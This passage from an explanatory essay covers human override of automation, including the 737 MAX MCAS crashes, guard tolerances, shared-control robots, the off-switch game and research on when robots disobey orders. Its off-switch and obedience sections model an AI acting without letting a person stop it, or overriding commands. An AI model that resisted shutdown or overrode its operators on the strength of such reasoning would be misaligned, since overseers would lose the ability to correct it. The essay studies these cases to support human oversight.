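| 100 | 13 | 2% | 15 failures |

A longer trial causes more failures at first but fewer in the long run. Better learning methods keep testing both modes and gradually shift towards the one that works. Their regret can grow more slowly than the number of nights, so the average regret per night approaches zero. But the town still suffers the failures that the program learns from, so low long-run regret is not enough if one mistake can destroy the plant.

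Regret can also fail to measure harm if the operator's skill depends on the rule. Suppose operators who often run the pump succeed on 75% of frosty nights, but those who rarely run it succeed on only 60%. If the program happens to choose AUTO more often early on, operators lose practice, and AUTO becomes the better choice at 62%. From then on, the program has no regret by the usual measure, even though keeping the operators in practice would have prevented 13 failures in every 100 frosty nights.

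### Learning when to stop

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study software that can give up control when its training no longer applies. The software learns a task by imitating an expert, then has to perform it in changed conditions. It has recordings of what the expert saw and did in the original conditions, but only of what the expert saw in the new ones.

Several policies (rules for choosing actions) may fit the original recordings equally well but differ in new situations. The software follows one of them and compares it with a small group of others, called validators. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

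The group of validators can be small because of a symmetry. Suppose the expert's policy and 19 validators are random draws from the same pool. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in use, so the chance that the expert's policy disagrees before all 19 validators is at most 1 in 20. Goel and colleagues use game theory to extend this argument to an expert whose policy isn't a random draw. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on how long the task lasts.

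The method limits *stopped regret*, the software's loss up to the moment it stops minus the expert's loss up to the same moment. It also limits how often the software stops in the original conditions, since software that always stopped would have no stopped regret but would be useless. In the simplest case, quadrupling the number of recordings of each kind halves both limits.

These limits don't require a model of the operator, but they don't include anything that happens after the stop. A self-driving car that gives up control in the middle of a bend, with the driver asleep, could have zero stopped regret. If drivers learn that the car gives up control whenever it is unsure, they may pay less attention, and their takeovers could get worse without changing the measured regret. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry roads that pulls over safely in a blizzard. Doing so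 requires either a backup that can handle those conditions or a driver who is ready to take the wheel.

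## What is lost when the operator is restricted

Any scheme that limits the operator depends on the automation correctly identifying bad commands. Suppose a guard at the pumping station keeps the operator's pump speed close to the one the automatic unit recommends. While the float works, this prevents a good deal of harm. If the float sticks at 2.8 metres, an operator who has read the painted scale will know what is wrong and turn the dial down, but the guard will turn it back up and the tank will overflow.

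### How much freedom a correction needs

The earlier limit on an operator's losses applies when the guard uses the true value of each action. Suppose instead that the guard uses estimates, each wrong by at most *δ*, and permits any action whose estimated value is within *ε* of the highest estimate.

The most that a permitted action can lose follows in three steps:

1. The guard may overvalue the permitted action, so its true value can be up to *δ* below its estimate.
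2. That estimate can be up to *ε* below the highest estimate.
3. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, which the guard may undervalue by up to *δ*.

Adding the three gaps gives

loss ≤ *ε* + 2*δ*

The permitted set may not include the truly best action. If the guard undervalues that action by *δ* and overvalues another that is nearly as good by *δ*, its estimate for the best action will be almost 2*δ* below its estimate for the other. The guard is certain to permit the best action only if *ε* is at least 2*δ*. When *ε* is 2*δ*, the loss is at most 4*δ*.

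If *ε* is zero, the guard permits only the action it rates highest, and the limit is 2*δ*. Making sure the operator can always correct the automation therefore doubles the largest possible loss.

Suppose the guard's estimates can be wrong by up to 5 units, and it has to judge three pump speeds.

| Pump speed | True value | Guard's estimate | Permitted if *ε* = 2 | Permitted if *ε* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
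| Low | 100 | 95 | No | Yes |
| Medium | 94 | 99 | Yes | Yes |
| High | 84 | 89 | No | Yes |

With the strict guard, every operator loses 6 units, including one who knows the low speed is best. With the loose guard, that operator loses nothing, but one who chooses badly can lose 16. The guaranteed limits are 12 units for the strict guard and 20 for the loose one. If operators choose only between the low and high speeds, the loose guard is better on average when they choose correctly more than 62.5% of the time.

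Both limits depend on *δ*, which designers can estimate only for the conditions they have thought of. A stuck float could make the guard's estimates wrong by 50 units instead of 5. The loose guard might then exclude the right speed too, and neither limit would hold.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two airliners crashed within five months, each after a single false reading set off an automatic system that the pilots could not overcome. The system, called MCAS, was new on the Boeing 737 MAX. It was meant to improve the aircraft's handling in manual flight when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high *angle of attack*). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

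MCAS added its own commands instead of blocking the pilots', so it was not strictly a guard. Pilots could reverse each command with electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, or resist it by pulling on the control column. But according to slides published by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF (2020), if the angle still appeared too steep five seconds after a pilot's correction, MCAS would push the nose down again, moving the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time. The design did not limit the total movement from repeated commands.

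| | Lion Air 610 (29 October 2018) | Ethiopian Airlines 302 (10 March 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| False reading | Left sensor about 21° too high | Left sensor jumped to 74.5° while the right one read about 15° |
| Greatest recorded or calculated pull on the column | 93 lb | 110 lb |
| Deaths | 189 | 157 |

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the Lion Air crash, gives a timeline of the crew's efforts to keep the nose up. After the flaps retracted for the second time, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes, and the crew trimmed it back up each time. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's corrections were mostly shorter than the captain's, and the stabiliser moved from 5.4 units to 0.3 (a lower setting pushes the nose further down). He warned that the aircraft was flying down, and the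 captain replied that it was OK. The recording ended about a minute after the handover.

The crew could have stopped MCAS. The day before, different pilots had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor with the cut-out switches and landed safely. But the accident crew didn't recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, and the first officer was searching a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS. KNKT judged MCAS's design and certification inadequate. The aviation site AirlineRatings reports that Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer.

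The Ethiopian crew had less time. According to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian account, MCAS issued four nose-down commands. The captain pulled with more than 90 lb of force against the first. The third did not move the stabiliser because, according to the bureau's preliminary report from April 2019, the crew had already used the cut-out switches. The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, and the first officer reported that trimming by hand wasn't working.

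More than two and a half minutes later, electric trim was working again. About five seconds after the crew last used it, the fourth command moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The aircraft went into a dive that a 110 lb pull did not stop, and the recordings ended within half a minute. The crew had found the override, but using it left them with a badly trimmed aircraft and no practical way to correct the trim.

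Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed. The French bureau, BEA (2023), accepts the findings on MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance before MCAS activated. The NTSB says that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators four months before the crash. Both objections can be right, but neither excuses the design. A safeguard that works only if the crew diagnoses a rare fault within seconds is weak, even if an ideal crew would have survived.

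### What resistance can reveal

The 21 corrections on the Lion Air flight were strong evidence that MCAS was wrong, but the design made no use of them. A system can be very reliable overall and still usually be wrong when a trained operator keeps opposing it. As an invented example, suppose an automatic system correctly pushes the nose down on one flight in 10,000 and wrongly on one in 100,000. Pilots always resist when it is wrong, and resist on 1% of the flights when it is right. The system is then right on ten of every eleven flights where it acts, but if we count only the flights where pilots resist, it is wrong on ten of every eleven.

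Automatic recovery took nothing useful away from the unconscious F-16 student pilot it rescued in 2016, because he wasn't resisting and had no correction to make. Restriction is most valuable in cases like this, where the operator can't contribute, and most dangerous when the operator has information that the automation lacks.

### Actions the user cannot reach

An assistance system can make some actions impossible without openly rejecting a command. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) analyses a common design for robots that help people reach for things. The software treats the user's movements as evidence of which goal on a list they want, then takes the action with the highest expected value across the list.

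Suppose the list contains two cups, and the robot gives probability *p* to the user wanting the left one. Moving towards the left cup is worth 10 if that is the goal and 0 otherwise, and the reverse is true for the right cup. Backing away is worth −5 for either goal. No value of *p* makes backing away the best choice, so the user can't make the robot do it, even to avoid a child's hand. The robot would also never choose a middle path worth 4 for either goal, because moving towards one of the cups always has an expected value of at least 5.

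Aronson and Short prove that the software can choose only actions on the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that no other action is better for one goal without being worse for another. They also show that a robot moving freely in open space, with three points on a table as its goals, always heads for the triangle between them and stays inside, whatever the user does. Users can move the robot to any point in the triangle, but only by changing its estimate of what they want. Aronson and Short compare this to driving a car using only cruise control.

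The design also makes it hard for users to change their minds. The software adds up evidence without limit, so a user who has spent a minute moving towards one cup may need a similar effort to switch the software's prediction to the other. Aronson and Short propose multiplying the old evidence by a factor below 1 at each step. With a factor of 0.9, steady input builds up at most ten steps' worth of evidence.

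These results about shared control are mathematical and do not measure how often users need an unreachable action. A switched-control guard that ranks commands by a fixed list of goals can have the same gap. If the designer leaves out a goal, loosening the guard's tolerance may not restore the actions that serve it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a machine that wants to help a person has reason to let that person stop it. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose value to the person, *U*, it doesn't know. It has three options:

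- act at once, without letting the person intervene, which gives *U*
- switch itself off, which gives 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off

A perfectly rational person allows the action only when *U* is positive. Waiting is then never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if *U* could be either positive or negative given the robot's information, because the person's decision adds to that information.

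Real people make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10, the robot assigns probability *q* to its being good, and the person judges it correctly with probability *p*. Acting at once is worth 10(2*q* − 1) on average, and waiting for the person's decision is worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1). When *q* is above 1/2, waiting is better exactly when *p* > *q*, meaning the person is more likely to judge the action correctly than the robot believes the action is to be good.

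| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting is

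*Δ* = *σ*² · *R* − |*μ*| · *C*

*R* is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty about the action's value favours waiting for the person's decision, while a strong expectation that the action is good or bad favours ignoring the person. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

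The answer reverses if the robot is overconfident. A robot that is 99% sure but right only 60% of the time will act at once and gain 2 units on average, whereas waiting for the person who is right 80% of the time would have gained 4. Making every robot very uncertain would prevent this, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot less confident than its evidence justifies also produces less value, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

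*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have. The robot's best choice then depends on just five statistics, though a designer still has to estimate them.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Waiting can be a mistake even if the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the person knows which operating system version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

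| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code at once and waits only when the code is new, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, always waiting is among the best policies. For example, if an operator at the pumping station can see both the panel and the painted scale, the automatic unit has no extra information that would justify resisting. When the person knows only some of what the assistant knows, giving them more information can make the best assistant wait less often. Better displays are still worth having, because more information never lowers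 the best result the pair can achieve.

These models assume that waiting has no downside and that switching off has a known value. Neither assumption held in the 737 MAX cockpits, where delay was dangerous and using the cut-out switches to turn off MCAS also disabled electric trim.

### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives repeated orders from an imperfect person. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, then does what is best by that estimate, even if the latest order was different. With a correct model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Eventually, it follows orders only when they are the best choice.

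People who make many mistakes gain the most in the long run, but they gain more slowly because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

This gain can turn into a loss if the automatic unit has a wrong model of the operator's preferences. Suppose the unit estimates those preferences from two features, the water level and the cost of electricity. The operator also cares about water quality, and sometimes runs the pump hard to flush the pipes. The unit's model can't represent water quality, so the unit treats a sensible order as a mistake.

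In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot missing relevant features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to operators should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

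Errors about how often the person makes mistakes can be less serious. A robot can infer the person's preferences by choosing those that make the person's past orders most likely (the *maximum likelihood* estimate). A wrong figure for the person's error rate doesn't change this robot's actions, though it can change those of the theoretically optimal robot. The maximum likelihood robot is also at least as likely to obey the first order as any other robot that infers preferences from orders.

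The robot can use that tendency to detect missing features. It obeys its first ten orders, say, and calculates how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it had seen. With a correct model, that should be nearly all of them. If it would have rejected many, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

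The simulated people made mistakes according to a simple formula, and each decision was independent of the next. Real operators make systematic errors, and one bad order can limit later options. The results are best read as a warning about confident models, not as an estimate of how often machines should disobey.

### Overriding and stopping under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

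These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including hiring and safety components in the water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Aircraft and cars have their own regulations, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

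In the guard, a full right to override means that *ε* has no upper limit for the person in charge. The operator can then always correct the automation, but nothing limits the loss when the operator is wrong. The words "appropriate and proportionate" leave room for some restrictions, and the case of the toddler in the car would be a strong candidate for one.

The requirement for a safe state matters as much as the stop button. The off-switch game gives switching off a value of zero, as though stopping were always harmless. Stopping is nearly harmless at the pumping station, because the tank holds hours of water, but on the Ethiopian flight the cut-out switches stopped the automation without making the aircraft safe. Article 14 also requires that overseers can understand a system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, which would help them recognise when to stop it, though having the right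 to stop it doesn't ensure that they will do so in time.

### Designs that keep correction possible

The US regulator's review of the 737 MAX (FAA, 2022) lists safety issues including MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands after resetting, and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing's redesign compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. Differences of 21° and 59° would have been easy to detect. The redesign also allows only one command each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and ensures that pilots can overcome that command with the control column alone.

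Independent sensors reduce the chance of a large *δ*. Suppose one sensor fails on one flight in 10,000. If their failures are independent, two such sensors would both fail on one flight in 100 million. But if 1% of failures affect both sensors, because of ice or a shared power supply, both would fail on about one flight in a million. A shared dependence of this kind made the position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* ineffective.

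When two sensors disagree, the system can't determine which one is right. The usual response is to switch off the protection, as happened with the stall protection on Air France 447. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but two sensors with the same fault can still outvote the working one.

Limiting the automation's authority helps even if *δ* is unknown. If the automatic unit could change the pump speed by only 10% from the operator's setting, no sensor error could make it move the speed further. The limit has to cover the total of all its commands, because MCAS did its damage by repeating a command that was itself limited. But automation with little authority can't rescue anyone from a serious mistake. An F-16 in a steep dive needs a hard pull-up, so Auto GCAS has strong authority for a short time.

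Requiring a deliberate override can prevent most careless takeovers while keeping most of the operator's useful corrections. The operator might have to lift a cover and hold a key for three seconds to release the guard. Suppose this cuts the watchful operator's needless takeovers from 10% of good nights to 1%, but also cuts the share of stuck floats caught from 82% to 70%. If the float sticks on 1% of nights, the operator's benefit over automation alone rises slightly, from 0.62 units a night to 0.68. If it sticks on 0.1% of nights, the benefit rises from -0.12 units a night to 0.05.

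The extra step must be short compared with the time available. A three-second delay is negligible at the pumping station but could be fatal in a cockpit. The step also won't stop a determined operator from doing harm, so it lacks the guarantee that a strict guard provides.

Logging each override can help the next operator and investigators. The Lion Air crew who saved the aircraft on 28 October reported several faults after landing, but not that the stick shaker had activated or that they had used the cut-out switches. An automatic record of the override could have alerted the engineers and the next crew that the problem was much more serious than reported. Repeated overrides can also be evidence that the automation's model is missing something, much as disagreement with early orders is in Milli and colleagues' simulations.

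This works only if operators don't expect to be punished for every override that turns out to be unnecessary. If they do, some will leave the guard in control to protect themselves, and the log will show fewer needless takeovers while operators more often fail to take over when they should.
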